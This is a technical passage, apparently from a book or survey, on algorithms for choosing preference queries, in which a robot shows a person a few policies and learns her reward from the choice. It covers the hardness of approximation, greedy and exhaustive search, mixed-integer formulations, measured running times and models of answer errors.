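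Feige (1998) proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of the best coverage that exceeds 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt.

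The proof turns logical formulas into coverage problems. If some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula, then k of the sets cover all the points. If every assignment leaves at least a certain fraction of the clauses unsatisfied, then no k sets cover much more than 63.2% of the points. An algorithm with a better guarantee could tell these two kinds of formula apart, which is known to be NP-hard. Feige also rules out algorithms that only estimate how much the best k sets would cover. Since the highest EPU equals the highest EUS, estimating the value of the best question is equally hard.

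This limit applies when k is part of the input and may be large. If k is fixed at 2, a computer can find the best pair of n listed options by evaluating all of the roughly n²/2 pairs. For any fixed k, the number of evaluations in an exhaustive search is polynomial in n. Viappiani and Boutilier consider fixed k more relevant to recommender systems, because a screen has room for only a few products, while the catalogue may contain thousands. A robot that shows two policies should accept 75% because there are too many policies to list, which makes even a search polynomial in n impractical. Feige's theorem doesn't supply the reason, since k is fixed in this case.

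*Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) describes a family of methods between greedy construction and exhaustive search. These methods try every set of q items as a starting point and complete each one greedily. With q = 0, this is the ordinary greedy method. With q = 1 and k = 2, it tries every first option with its best partner, so it finds the best pair. In the running example, it would find {A, B} by starting from A. For k = 3, trying every first option raises the guarantee from 70.4% to 83.3%.

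This takes computation that grows like n^(q+1) for a fixed k. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that no algorithm with that order of computation can guarantee more for submodular functions in general. So greedy construction has the best possible guarantee for this class among methods whose computation grows only linearly with the number of options. An algorithm that exploited the special form of the EUS could exceed this limit, but not Feige's.

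Better guarantees are available for particular problems. Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, show that the factor improves if the greedy set and the best set share members. With three options in the example, the greedy set {M, C, A} shares two policies with the best set and reaches 90% of the optimum. The robot cannot normally know the overlap in advance. Laitila and Moilanen also improve the guarantee for sets that contain at least half of all available items, but a question with a handful of policies out of billions is far smaller than that.

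The same 1 − 1/e limit applies to a problem that resembles estimating the value of a question. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies the value of perfect information in decision trees, where chance events and choices alternate. The decision maker cannot tell some situations apart, but she never forgets what she has seen or done. The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the value of perfect information within a factor better than 1 − 1/e. The proof encodes a coverage problem in a tree so that this value equals the largest number of elements that k sets can cover, then applies Feige's theorem.

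Their value of perfect information differs from the EVOI. The tree comes without payoffs, and the value is the largest ratio, over all possible non-negative payoffs, between what the decision maker can earn with full information and without it. In the running example the payoffs are known, so the corresponding ratio is 20.5/12, or about 1.7, and the robot can compute it by solving one ordinary decision process for each reward candidate. If the table were blank, the answer would be 4, because someone could fill it in so that a different policy was the only good one under each candidate. The problem is hard in larger trees because it requires finding the payoffs that maximize this ratio. Berker and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the number of situations the decision maker confuses with one another stays bounded. Their theorem matters to a designer who has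 to judge a source of information before knowing the payoffs, but it doesn't make it harder for a robot with a list of reward candidates to work out what a question is worth.

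## Finding the next policy without listing all policies

A shop can find the option with the largest marginal gain by checking every item in its catalogue, but a robot has too many policies to check each one. The test grid of Zhang and colleagues has 150 states and three actions, so there are 3¹⁵⁰ (about 4 × 10⁷¹) deterministic policies. Their method turns each step into an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle without listing any policies.

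The first policy is simply the best one for the mean reward. From the second step on, the robot has to find the policy π that maximises

gain(π, S) = Σ b(r) · max( V(π, r) − m(S, r), 0 )

where m(S, r) is again the highest value that any policy in the set S has under r. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues draw this as an area. Each candidate has a column as high as m(S, r), and the best new policy is the one that adds the most area above the columns.

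Because of the maximum, a policy that does worse than the earlier options under some candidates does not have its gain reduced, since the person can still pick one of those options. A good addition may therefore be terrible under half the candidates. Without the maximum, the gain would be the policy's expected value minus a constant, and the robot would find M a second time.

### A policy as a table of expected visits

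The method describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a table x whose entry x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot is in state s and takes action a. The policy's value is the sum of these entries multiplied by the rewards:

V(π, r) = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

This is linear in x for every candidate r. But not every table of numbers belongs to a policy, because the robot can only act in a state as often as it arrives there. For every state s′,

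Σ x(s′, a′) = Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, s′) + start(s′)

The left side adds up the robot's actions in s′. The right side adds up its arrivals from all states and actions, where T is the transition probability and start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the rest. If the robot steps north from its starting cell, it lands in the cell to the north with probability 0.95 + 0.05/3, or about 0.967, and in each of the two diagonal cells with probability 0.017. The entries for each of these cells must add up to the probability of landing there.

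Any non-negative table that satisfies the equations describes a policy. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) recovers the policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state, which gives the probability of taking that action there. It also discounts later visits so that the totals stay finite in a process that never ends. On the grid, 450 numbers and 150 equations replace a list of 3¹⁵⁰ policies. If the robot knows the reward, finding the best table is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

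Some tables describe policies that randomise, but the robot gains nothing by using them. If it tosses a coin to choose between two policies, the mixture's margin over the set under each candidate is the average of the two policies' margins. The positive part of an average is never larger than the average of the positive parts, so at least one of the two policies does at least as well as the mixture.

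### One switch for each candidate

The maximum in the gain is not linear. Zhang and colleagues remove it by giving each reward candidate a variable z(r) that must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. A second variable, y(r), stands for the candidate's contribution to the gain:

maximise Σ b(r) · y(r)

subject to, for every candidate r,

(i) y(r) ≤ Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) − m(S, r) + L · (1 − z(r))

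(ii) y(r) ≤ L · z(r)

(iii) z(r) is 0 or 1

together with the arrival equations and x(s, a) ≥ 0. L is a constant at least as large as any difference in value that can occur.

If z(r) is 1, constraint (i) limits y(r) to the margin by which the new policy beats the set under r, and (ii) has no effect. If z(r) is 0, the L in (i) makes that constraint too loose to matter, and (ii) limits y(r) to 0. The solver is maximising, so it raises every y(r) to its limit and sets each z(r) to whichever value allows the larger y(r). Each y(r) therefore equals the margin if that is positive and zero otherwise, as the formula for the gain requires.

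The running example has one decision with four possible actions, so the arrival equations only require four numbers to add up to 1. After the first step, the set is {M}, and m is 12 under every candidate. The table shows what the program can achieve with some of the 16 switch settings.

| Candidates switched on | Best policy | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | C | 2.25 |
| r1, r2 | A | 4 |
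| r1, r3 | C | 4.5 |
| r3, r4 | B | 4 |
| r2, r4 | M | 0 |
| r1, r2, r3 | C | 1.5 |
| all four | M | 0 |

The best setting switches on r1 and r3 and returns C, with a gain of (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5. Also switching on r2 would include C's shortfall of 12 under r2, lowering the objective to 1.5.

An unnecessarily large L slows the solver, although Zhang and colleagues call L an arbitrarily large number. Solvers usually start by allowing the switches to take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the gain. They then fix the switches one after another until the bound matches the gain of the best policy found. In the example, L = 12 is just large enough, and the fractional version's upper bound is 6. With L = 100 the bound is 50, which is too loose to be useful when the true gain is 4.5.

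### Which policies can appear in a best set

Once the switches are set, the terms m(S, r) are constants, so the new policy maximises the sum of b(r) · V(π, r) over the candidates that are switched on. This makes it the optimal policy for the belief-weighted mean of those candidates' rewards. For example, M is optimal for the mean of all four candidates, and C is optimal for the mean of r1 and r3.

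If answers are noiseless, some set with the highest EUS has the same structure, consisting entirely of policies that are each optimal for the mean reward of a subset of the candidates. We can prove this by taking any best set, grouping the candidates by the policy the person would pick under each, and replacing each policy with the optimal one for its group's mean reward. The replacement cannot lower the total value within any group, and letting the person choose freely from the new set cannot lower the value either, so the new set is also a best set. If a policy has an empty group, or two groups lead to the same policy, the robot can fill the free place with the optimal policy for any other subset.

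Zhang and colleagues' claim that every policy in the best set must have this form is slightly too strong. {A, B, C} already achieves 20.5, the value of complete knowledge, so it is still a best set if the robot adds a fourth policy that nobody would ever pick. The claim does hold for every policy that the person has some chance of picking.

This result reduces the search from 3¹⁵⁰ policies to at most 2ⁿ − 1 subsets of the n candidates. Ten candidates have 1,023 subsets, few enough for the robot to plan for each one and run ordinary greedy selection on the resulting list, but thirty have more than a billion. The robot can't identify the right subset in advance, because that subset consists of the candidates under which the new policy will beat the set, and the robot doesn't have that policy yet.

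Planning for each candidate separately is not enough. Suppose four candidates, r1 to r4, are equally likely, and each has a specialist policy worth 20 under that candidate and nothing under the others. One compromise policy is worth 15 under r1 and r2, and another is worth 15 under r3 and r4. Each compromise is worth nothing under the other two candidates. The two compromises together have an EUS of 15, compared with 10 for any two specialists.

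Zhang and colleagues also try a method that avoids the mixed-integer program. It draws subsets of the candidates at random, plans for the mean reward of each subset, and keeps the set of policies with the highest EUS. This method has no guarantee, and with ten candidates the chance of drawing a particular subset is about one in a thousand.

Oh and Kim's algorithm lists every policy that is optimal for some reward function in a continuous region of possible rewards. Each policy is optimal throughout a zone with flat sides, and the algorithm crosses each side into the neighbouring zone until it has visited them all. Apart from ties, the list contains all the policies the robot needs, because the mean of several reward functions in the region also lies in the region. The running time grows only linearly with the length of the list, but the list can be very long.

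### Why a single step can be hard

The computation for each step grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, but Zhang and colleagues note that in the worst case it grows combinatorially with the number of reward candidates. The following example shows that a different formulation would not avoid this in general.

A robot assigns people to a red or a blue team, one after another, and some pairs of people are rivals. Each rival pair, say Ann and Bob, produces two equally likely reward candidates. One awards a point for putting Ann on red and a point for putting Bob on blue, and the other awards a point for putting Ann on blue and a point for putting Bob on red. A plan that separates them earns 2 under one candidate and 0 under the other, while a plan that keeps them together earns 1 under both, so every plan has an expected value of 1. The robot can also skip the task and earn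 1.1 under every candidate.

Greedy construction starts with the policy of skipping. For each rival pair that a second policy separates, it adds 0.9 under one candidate, and it adds nothing for the other pairs. Finding the best second policy therefore means separating as many rival pairs as possible, which is the maximum cut problem and is NP-hard. Feige's limit on greedy selection concerned large sets, but this difficulty arises when choosing the second policy of a two-option question.

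*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) also chooses policies greedily, one for each agent in a team. Finding the next policy is easier there because an agent's marginal reward is defined on individual states and actions, so each step is an ordinary planning problem. The algorithm guarantees half the value of the best team, minus a sampling error. In a policy query, by contrast, the person compares the total values of whole policies, and the maximum over those totals doesn't split into separate rewards for each state.

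A continuous belief is harder to handle because the program needs a finite list of candidates. The robot can draw a sample of reward functions from its belief and treat them as equally likely candidates. If the sample gives the EUS of every pair of policies to within δ, and no policy has a negative value, the greedy pair reaches at least 75% of the optimum minus 1.75δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 67,000 sampled reward functions are enough to make δ 5% of the range of values on the grid, with 95% confidence. This bound is cautious, and far fewer may be enough in practice. But each sampled reward function adds a switch to the program, so a sample large enough for accuracy may be too large for the solver.

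### What remains of the guarantee when a step is inexact

A solver that runs out of time can still return the best policy it has found. Suppose that each step achieves at least a share α of the largest possible marginal gain. An exact step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum, so an inexact one closes at least α/k. After k steps, the greedy set has at least the fraction

1 − (1 − α/k)^k

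of the value of the best set. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Influence Maximization* (2019) states this formula, and *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (2016) proves a version for teams of robots, where each item is a route that the algorithm finds by solving a subproblem. According to *Mini-batch Submodular Maximization* (2024), Goundan and Schulz had introduced approximate steps of this kind in 2007.

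A solver for mixed-integer programs also reports an upper bound on the gain, so the robot can calculate a lower bound on α. If the solver stops at a policy that gains 4 and has shown that no policy gains more than 5, α is at least 0.8. For a set of two, the guarantee then falls from 75% to 64%, or to 70% if the calculation accounts for the first step being exact. The bound on the improvement over not asking becomes 1 − (1 − α/k)^(k−1). For two options this is α/2, so here it falls from 50% to 40%.

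The share must refer to the marginal gain, not the total value. In the example, a robot that adds nothing to {M} already has 12 of the 16.5 points that an exact second step would reach, which is 73% of the total even though the robot has achieved none of the 4.5-point gain.

An inexact step can also turn out better than an exact one. If the solver stops at A instead of C, the robot ends up with {M, A}, which is the better question despite its lower EUS.

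Errors may also be a fixed number of points. *Submodular meets Structured* (2014), which deals with exponentially large collections of items, allows both kinds of error and shows that the final set loses at most the sum of the fixed errors. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) applies the same analysis to a problem in robust optimisation and shows that if the estimated values of sets are off by at most δ, the gain at each step is within 2δ of the best. The gap reaches 2δ when the robot overrates the policy it chooses by δ and underrates the best one by δ.

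### Following the gradient instead

For problems with many reward candidates, Zhang and colleagues suggest policy gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small adjustments. These methods avoid the switches, but they can get stuck. A small change to the policy affects the gain only through the candidates under which the policy already beats the set. If the search starts at a policy that does worse than the set under every candidate, the gain is flat and gives no direction. If it starts at A in the example, only r1 and r2 count. A is already the best policy for those two, so the search stays at A and never finds C.

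Recommender systems have the same problem with large catalogues. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, treat each item as a point that can move freely through the space of attributes, and adjust all the options in a question together. The resulting points may not match any real product. Replacing each point with the nearest product could produce two items that differ only in an uninformative way, so for each possible answer the method instead uses the real item that would be best given that answer. This is the replacement step from the proof about the EUS and the EPU.

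On 5,000 synthetic items, one version of this method found first questions with an average EVOI of 3.27, compared with 3.08 for greedy construction and 3.36 for exhaustive search. With a million books and five options, the gradient methods were also several times faster than greedy construction. But the results depended on the starting points. On the book data, one way of choosing them gave an EVOI of about 0.076, while other methods reached 0.089. Vendrov and colleagues restart the search several times to reduce this problem, but restarts don't bound the loss.

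Wilson, Hutter and Deisenroth combine the two approaches in *Maximizing acquisition functions for Bayesian optimization* (2018). They choose points one at a time, using a gradient search for each. They justify this on the grounds that objectives that are an expected maximum, like the EUS, have diminishing returns. The closer each search comes to the largest gain, the stronger the greedy guarantee. But a gradient search, unlike a mixed-integer solver, gives no upper bound on that gain, so α is unknown.

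*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) optimises all the options at once for the same expected maximum. It proves that an exact maximiser is a best question if answers are noiseless, but not that the search finds one. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) works with the EPU directly for questions with two options, searching jointly for the options and the choice the machine would make after each answer. If the belief about the options' values is a Gaussian process, so the values of any group of options are jointly normal, an exact formula gives the expected value after each answer. This removes one source of approximation, but the search can still stop at a local optimum.

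Greedy selection can also run on a short list of policies prepared in advance. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) studies such lists for language models that must balance several objectives. For every weighting of the objectives, some policy on the list must achieve at least (1 − ε) times the best value, minus δ. If each reward candidate is a weighting of the same objectives, so is the mean of any subset of candidates. Because of the structure of the best set, some k policies on the list are then worth at least (1 − ε) · OPT − δ, where OPT is the value of the best set of k among all policies. Greedy selection from the list is guaranteed at least its usual share of that value. The robot must be able to plan well for any single weighting, and the list gets longer as ε and δ shrink, but its length doesn't depend on the number of reward candidates in the belief.

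## What greedy construction costs compared with exhaustive search

Greedy construction can lose up to a quarter of the best pair's value, so it has to save a lot of computation to be worth using. The saving is large and easy to measure for a catalogue of products, but the two methods are closer for a robot's policies, because a robot with only a few reward candidates can find the best question exactly.

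### Counting the evaluations

Suppose a list has N options, and the machine represents its belief by l reward functions. These can be the reward candidates themselves or a sample from a continuous belief. Viappiani and Boutilier work out how the computation grows with N, l and the set size k.

To compute the EPU of one set, the machine updates its belief for each of the k answers and finds the best option under each updated belief. It therefore scores all N options against l reward functions k times, which takes about N·k·l operations. The number of sets grows like N^k, so searching all of them for the highest EPU takes on the order of N^(k+1)·k·l operations.

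The EUS of a set depends only on the values of its k options under the l reward functions, so an exhaustive search by EUS takes on the order of N^k·k·l operations. With noiseless answers, this search also finds a best question. The theorem that equates the two maxima therefore reduces the work by a factor of N, even without greedy construction. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) uses the same shortcut for pairs of outcomes that vary continuously. Such pairs cannot be listed one by one, and a direct search has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Scoring a pair by its expected maximum removes the inner problem.

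Greedy construction evaluates at most N sets in each of its k steps, and each evaluation takes up to k·l operations, so the total is at most N·k²·l. The machine can remove one factor of k by storing the highest value in the set so far under each reward function. It then compares each new option with one number per reward function instead of up to k − 1.

For a question that shows three of 187 options, the numbers are as follows.

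| Method | Order of growth | Work for N = 187, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search by EPU | N^(k+1)·k·l | 1,072,445 sets, with 561 expected values for each |
| Exhaustive search by EUS | N^k·k·l | 1,072,445 sets |
| Greedy construction by EUS | N·k²·l | at most 561 sets |

The 561 in the top row comes from scoring 187 options after each of the three possible answers. Calculating the EPU of a single question therefore takes roughly as much computation as building the whole greedy set. Allowing a fourth option multiplies the number of possible sets by 46, but adds at most 187 evaluations to greedy construction.

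### Measured times

Viappiani and Boutilier timed greedy construction and exhaustive search on 81 synthetic items, 187 rental listings from a student housing database and 506 entries from a Boston housing dataset. Their exhaustive search compares query sets by expected utility of selection (EUS).

| Options | k | Number of sets | Exhaustive search (seconds) | Greedy construction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
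| 81 synthetic items | 3 | 85,320 | 36.21 | 0.03 |
| 81 synthetic items | 5 | 25,621,596 | 289.21 | 0.04 |
| 187 rentals | 2 | 17,391 | 2.55 | 0.06 |
| 187 rentals | 3 | 1,072,445 | 97.95 | 0.07 |
| 506 houses | 2 | 127,765 | 41.26 | 0.06 |

On the rental data, greedy construction is about 40 times faster for pairs and 1,400 times faster for sets of three. The 289.21 seconds for exhaustive search over sets of five synthetic items is oddly low. That search covers 300 times as many sets as the search for sets of three, yet it took only eight times as long. Viappiani and Boutilier don't explain why. At the same time per set, it would have taken three hours, and the advantage of greedy construction would be even larger.

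Simulated users also answered a series of two-option questions about the rentals without error. After each answer, the system recommended the rental with the highest expected value, and the experiment measured how much worse that rental was than the user's true favourite. Greedy construction did almost as well as exhaustive search, and the system found the favourite after roughly 10 to 15 questions. Both methods choose each question as if it were the last, so neither necessarily finds the best series.

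The times in the table don't include updating the belief. The system represented its belief by 50,000 sampled reward functions and took less than a second to reweight them after an answer. But every four to eight questions, too few samples still carried much weight, and drawing new ones took 30 to 60 seconds, or about 4 to 15 seconds per question. An exhaustive search for the best pair of rentals takes 2.55 seconds, so greedy construction would shorten the conversation only slightly. For sets of three, exhaustive search takes longer than the resampling, so greedy construction is worthwhile. A robot with a short list of reward candidates and noiseless answers doesn't need to resample, since it only crosses candidates off the list.

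### Larger catalogues

These simulations used at most 506 options and a few dozen simulated users. Vendrov and colleagues later tested much larger catalogues. To choose two of 1,682 films, greedy construction took 0.01 seconds and exhaustive search took more than a day. There are 1.4 million pairs of films, not many more than the sets of three rentals that Viappiani and Boutilier searched in 98 seconds. The computers and programs differed, but much of the difference between 98 seconds and more than a day probably comes from the extra factor of N. Vendrov and colleagues' exhaustive search maximises the EVOI directly, so for every pair it has to find the best of 1,682 films after each answer.

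With a million books, greedy construction took 0.77 seconds to choose a pair using 100 sampled reward functions, and 4.26 seconds using 500. Choosing a set of five with 500 samples took 17.62 seconds. These times fit the formula fairly well. Five times as many samples took 5.5 times as long, and going from two options to five took about four times as long. But 17 seconds is a long pause in a conversation, and the gradient methods took only one to three seconds.

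On the film data, with simulated users who sometimes made mistakes, greedy construction and exhaustive search both needed six two-option questions to cut the loss from just under 0.3 to 0.03. However, greedy construction's first question had an EVOI of at most 0.0725, while a search of only the ten pairs among the five films with the highest expected value found one with an EVOI of 0.084. With five options per question, greedy construction had the best first question of any method tested, with an EVOI of 0.167, compared with 0.134 for showing the top five films. As with the laptops, the options that look best individually can be too similar to make a good set.

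### Skipping evaluations with old gains

Because of diminishing returns, greedy construction can skip some evaluations, using a technique called lazy evaluation. An option's gain can't grow as the set gets larger, so its gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on its gain now. If that earlier gain is below the best gain computed so far in the current step, the machine doesn't need to evaluate the option again in that step.

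The robot keeps the options in order of their most recent gains, highest first. At each step it recomputes gains from the top of the list and stops when the next old gain is lower than the best new one. With the two weak plans included, the running example has six options. Each weak plan is worth 5 under two candidates and nothing under the others. The first step evaluates all six options and gives M a gain of 12, C 10.5, A and B 10 each, and the weak plans 2.5 each. After adding M, the robot recomputes C's gain and gets 4.5. The old gains of A and B are higher than 4.5, so it recomputes both and gets 4 for each. The next old gain is 2.5, so the robot adds C without recomputing the gains of the weak plans.

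Apart from ties, lazy evaluation builds the same set as ordinary greedy construction. Since the first step always evaluates all N options, lazy evaluation can reduce the number of evaluations by a factor of k at most. Viappiani and Boutilier report that later steps often need very few evaluations, and their timings are consistent with this. On the rental data, their lazy version took 0.06 seconds for two options and 0.09 seconds for seven. Lazy evaluation would not be safe with the EPU, because an option's gain in EPU can grow.

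A robot that finds each policy with a mixed-integer program has no list of old gains, but it can still use the fact that adding a policy never gains more than adding the one before it did. The solver can therefore take each gain as an upper limit on the next.

### Query iteration

Query iteration, the local search that repeats the replacement step until the EUS stops rising, is another fast way to build a set.

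One round takes about as much computation as finding the EPU of one set. Viappiani and Boutilier found that the search usually ends after a few rounds, and the search took between 0.01 and 0.03 seconds in all their timings. The advantage is greater for a robot. Each new policy is the best one for the mean reward of a group of candidates, so a round requires solving at most k ordinary planning problems and no mixed-integer program.

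The result depends on the starting set. In the running example, the search reaches the best pair, {A, B}, from {M, A}, but it cannot improve the greedy set, {M, C}. In the laptop example, if greedy construction has chosen x2 and x4, one round of the search replaces x2 with x1 and gives the best pair.

Viappiani and Boutilier suggest starting with the option that has the highest expected value. For each remaining place, the machine draws a reward function from its belief and adds the best option under that function, if that option beats everything already in the set. In the running example, the robot starts with M. If it draws r1 or r3, it adds C and gets stuck. If it draws r2 or r4, it adds A or B, and the next round gives {A, B}. Each attempt therefore has an even chance of finding the best pair, and the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is less than one in a thousand.

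The search has a weaker guarantee than greedy construction. When the search stops, the set's EUS equals its EPU, so the set is worth at least as much as the best single option. For pairs with non-negative values, that is at least 50% of the optimum, but the robot could get as much without asking anything. The suggested starting set ensures only that the EVOI is above zero. If the search starts from the greedy set instead, the result is at least as good as that set, so the greedy guarantee still holds. A designer can try both kinds of start and keep the best result.

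Experiments don't clearly favour either query iteration or greedy construction. In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulations with pairs of rentals, query iteration did reasonably well, but not as well as greedy construction. On the synthetic data of Vendrov and colleagues, query iteration's first question had an average EVOI of 3.33, compared with 3.08 for greedy construction and 3.36 for exhaustive search. They ran query iteration from ten starting sets, which may explain why it did better there. Over a series of questions, query iteration and greedy construction performed about equally, and both took seven questions to reduce the loss from 10.45 to 1.

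Vendrov and colleagues object that query iteration cannot handle very large catalogues, because each round generally has to score every item. This objection doesn't apply to a robot that can plan, because its planner finds the best policy for each answer without listing the other policies.

### The rock-collection experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared greedy policy queries with exhaustive search on the 5-by-30 grid. They placed rocks at random and divided them into as many groups as there were reward candidates. Under each candidate, the person wanted the rocks from one of these groups, and all candidates were equally likely.

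The experiments used three reward settings. In the first, every wanted rock is worth 1. In the second, wanted rocks are worth 2 under half of the candidates and 1 under the rest. In the third, wanted rocks are worth 5 under one candidate and 1 under the others, so the best question reveals whether that candidate is the true one.

For questions with two policies, greedy construction took much less time than exhaustive search and achieved an EVOI close to the optimum, matching it in the third setting. It was also faster than Zhang and colleagues' random search, with either 10 or 50 draws. Its questions were better than those from 10 draws in every setting, but better than those from 50 draws only in the third, where a random policy seldom collects the few valuable rocks.

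The paper is inconsistent about how many reward candidates it used when comparing greedy construction with the optimum. The caption of the relevant chart gives ten, but Zhang and colleagues write elsewhere that they could find the optimum only for five, and their later charts for ten contain placeholders where the optimum should be. Their slides repeat the conclusion without giving a number. The comparison is therefore uncertain for ten candidates. The evidence for five is sound, because separate charts show a small gap between greedy construction and the optimum for questions with two and four policies.

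*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) also used random search as a benchmark. Its program asks the designer of a robot to choose among five reward functions according to the behaviour each would produce. It takes these from a pool of 100, which contains about 75 million sets of five, too many to search exhaustively. Greedy construction needed about 500 evaluations per question and did as well as taking the best of 10,000 random sets. The best of so many random sets is almost certainly in the top 0.1% of all sets, but it may still be noticeably worse than the best possible set. The program also maximises information about the reward rather than the EUS, so this result supports greedy construction as a practical method but doesn't test its guarantee for policy queries.

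### When a robot can search exhaustively

Exhaustive search over policies is more practical than it appears from the experiment. The robot only has to consider policies that are optimal for the mean reward of some subset of the candidates, so it can plan once for each subset. That means solving 31 planning problems for five candidates and 1,023 for ten.

Zhang and colleagues write that they enumerated every possible choice of k subsets. Five candidates give 465 pairs of subsets, and ten give 522,753. If their program planned from scratch for every pair, that could explain why they found the larger problem too hard.

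Most of these pairs are unnecessary. Under each candidate, the person would pick only one policy from the set, so the robot only needs to consider ways of dividing the candidates into k groups that don't overlap. There are 511 ways to divide ten candidates into two groups, and 750 ways to divide them into eight. For each division, the robot finds the best policy for each group and adds up their values, weighted by the groups' probabilities. In the running example, there are seven ways to divide the candidates into two groups. The best division puts r1 and r2 in one group and r3 and r4 in the other. It has a value of 20 and gives the set {A, B}.

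Planning also takes little computation on this grid. The robot always moves north, so a single pass from the top row to the bottom finds the best policy for any reward function. Each pass considers 450 combinations of state and action, so all 1,023 subsets require about 460,000, which a modern computer can handle in seconds. The exhaustive method's long running times are therefore due more to how Zhang and colleagues carried out the search than to the difficulty of the problem.

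Greedy construction can also take exponential time, because in the worst case the solver may have to examine a large share of the 2ⁿ switch settings. In practice, the solver can often rule out many settings at once, whereas planning for every subset always takes 2ⁿ − 1 plans. With thirty candidates that is over a billion plans, so a good solver might find a question where exhaustive search would find none. Tests with five and ten candidates don't show whether the solver can handle thirty.

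Whether greedy construction is worthwhile also depends on how long planning takes. If one planning problem takes a minute, 1,023 of them take 17 hours. Greedy construction could then save time even with ten candidates, if the solver needs to examine only a small fraction of the switch settings.

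## When people answer with errors

So far we have assumed that the person always names the policy with the highest value under her true reward function. But people sometimes misread options, press the wrong button or struggle to tell similar policies apart. Viappiani and Boutilier study two models of such errors, and the guarantees are weaker under both.

### Two models of error

In the constant error model, the person picks each wrong option with the same small probability β. From a set of k options, she therefore picks the best one with probability

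α = 1 − (k−1)β

where β is below 1/k, so the best option is always the likeliest pick. This model suits slips of the hand, which are about equally likely whatever the options are worth.

The logistic answer model makes mistakes likelier when the options are close in value:

P(π picked, given r) = e^(γ·V(π, r)) / Σ e^(γ·V(π′, r)), summed over the policies π′ in q

If two options differ in value by z, the person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(γz)), where γ is the precision parameter. That probability is 27% if z is 1/γ and less than 1% if z is 5/γ. If γ is 0, she picks at random, and as γ grows, her error rate approaches zero. The right γ depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying γ by ten.

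The robot still updates its belief by Bayes' rule, but an answer now makes some reward candidates less likely instead of ruling them out. The table gives the EVOI of three questions from the running example.

| Question | No errors | Constant errors, β = 0.1 | Logistic answers, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 8 | 6 | 5.6 |
| {A, M} | 8 | 6 | 2.6 |
| {M, C} | 4.5 | 3.45 | 1.8 |

Under constant errors, {A, M} is still as good a question as {A, B}. Under the logistic response model, it loses two thirds of its value because its options are closer in utility. With {A, B}, the person compares 20 with 0 and errs 12% of the time. With {A, M}, she errs 31% of the time when comparing 20 with 12, and 23% of the time when comparing 12 with 0. Without errors, {A, M} tied for the best question despite its low EUS. With logistic errors, {A, B} is the better question in this example, and it is also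 the better set to choose from.

### Constant errors

Under constant errors, each option added to a query gives the person another chance to choose wrongly. Without errors, adding C to {A, B} raises the EUS from 20 to 20.5. With β = 0.1, adding C lowers it from 18 to 17.4, so the EUS is no longer monotone.

The value of a set is still submodular when people answer with errors. Suppose the robot adds a policy π to a set S. Under one reward candidate r, if π beats everything in S, the value rises by α · (V(π, r) − m(S, r)), where α is the chance of a correct pick from the enlarged set. Otherwise the value changes by β · (V(π, r) − m(S, r)), which is zero or negative. If S is larger, m is at least as high and α is lower, so any gain from adding π is no larger than it would be for a smaller set, and any loss is no smaller.

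The best set to choose from also remains a best question if both may have any size up to k. Take a question q and let T(q) again contain the best policy after each answer. When the robot asks q, the person gives every answer with probability at least β, so the robot follows each policy in T(q) with probability at least β. If the robot shows her T(q) instead, she picks each inferior policy with probability exactly β and the best one the rest of the time, which is at least as good as asking q. So EUS(T(q)) ≥ EPU(q), and the rest of the noiseless proof still holds. The size can't be fixed at exactly k because T(q) may have fewer policies than q, and adding others would give her more ways to err.

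The guarantee for greedy construction needs monotonicity, because its proof assumes that adding the whole best set to the robot's set cannot make it worse. Viappiani and Boutilier turn to a randomised greedy method by Buchbinder and colleagues. At each step, the method lists the k options with the largest gains, replacing any that would make the set worse with a blank. It then draws one of the k entries at random and adds that option, or adds nothing if the entry is blank. On average over these draws, the final set has at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the optimal value.

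This is a weak promise. For pairs with non-negative values, the best single option already guarantees half of the optimum without a question.

Ordinary greedy construction gives a better bound if the robot builds the set as though answers were noiseless. The person picks the best option with probability α, so the set keeps at least a fraction α of its noiseless EUS, and errors cannot raise the optimal EUS. The guarantee is therefore α times the noiseless factor, or 67.5% for pairs with β = 0.1. For pairs, α is above one half, so the guarantee always exceeds the randomised method's 1/e. For longer lists, the randomised method has the better guarantee only if α is below a threshold of about 52% to 58%, depending on k.

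### How much logistic errors can lose

The EUS under logistic answers is neither monotone nor submodular. Suppose γ is 1 and a set contains a single option worth 1. If the robot adds an option worth 0, the person picks it 27% of the time and the EUS falls by 0.27. If the set also contains an option worth 10, she hardly ever picks the option worth 0, and adding it lowers the EUS by less than 0.001. The gain from adding the option is therefore higher for the larger set, which violates the diminishing returns that submodularity requires.

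Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this difficulty by building the set for noiseless answers and then bounding what the errors can lose. For two options that differ by z, the expected loss is the gap multiplied by the chance of a mistake:

loss(z) = z / (1 + e^(γz))

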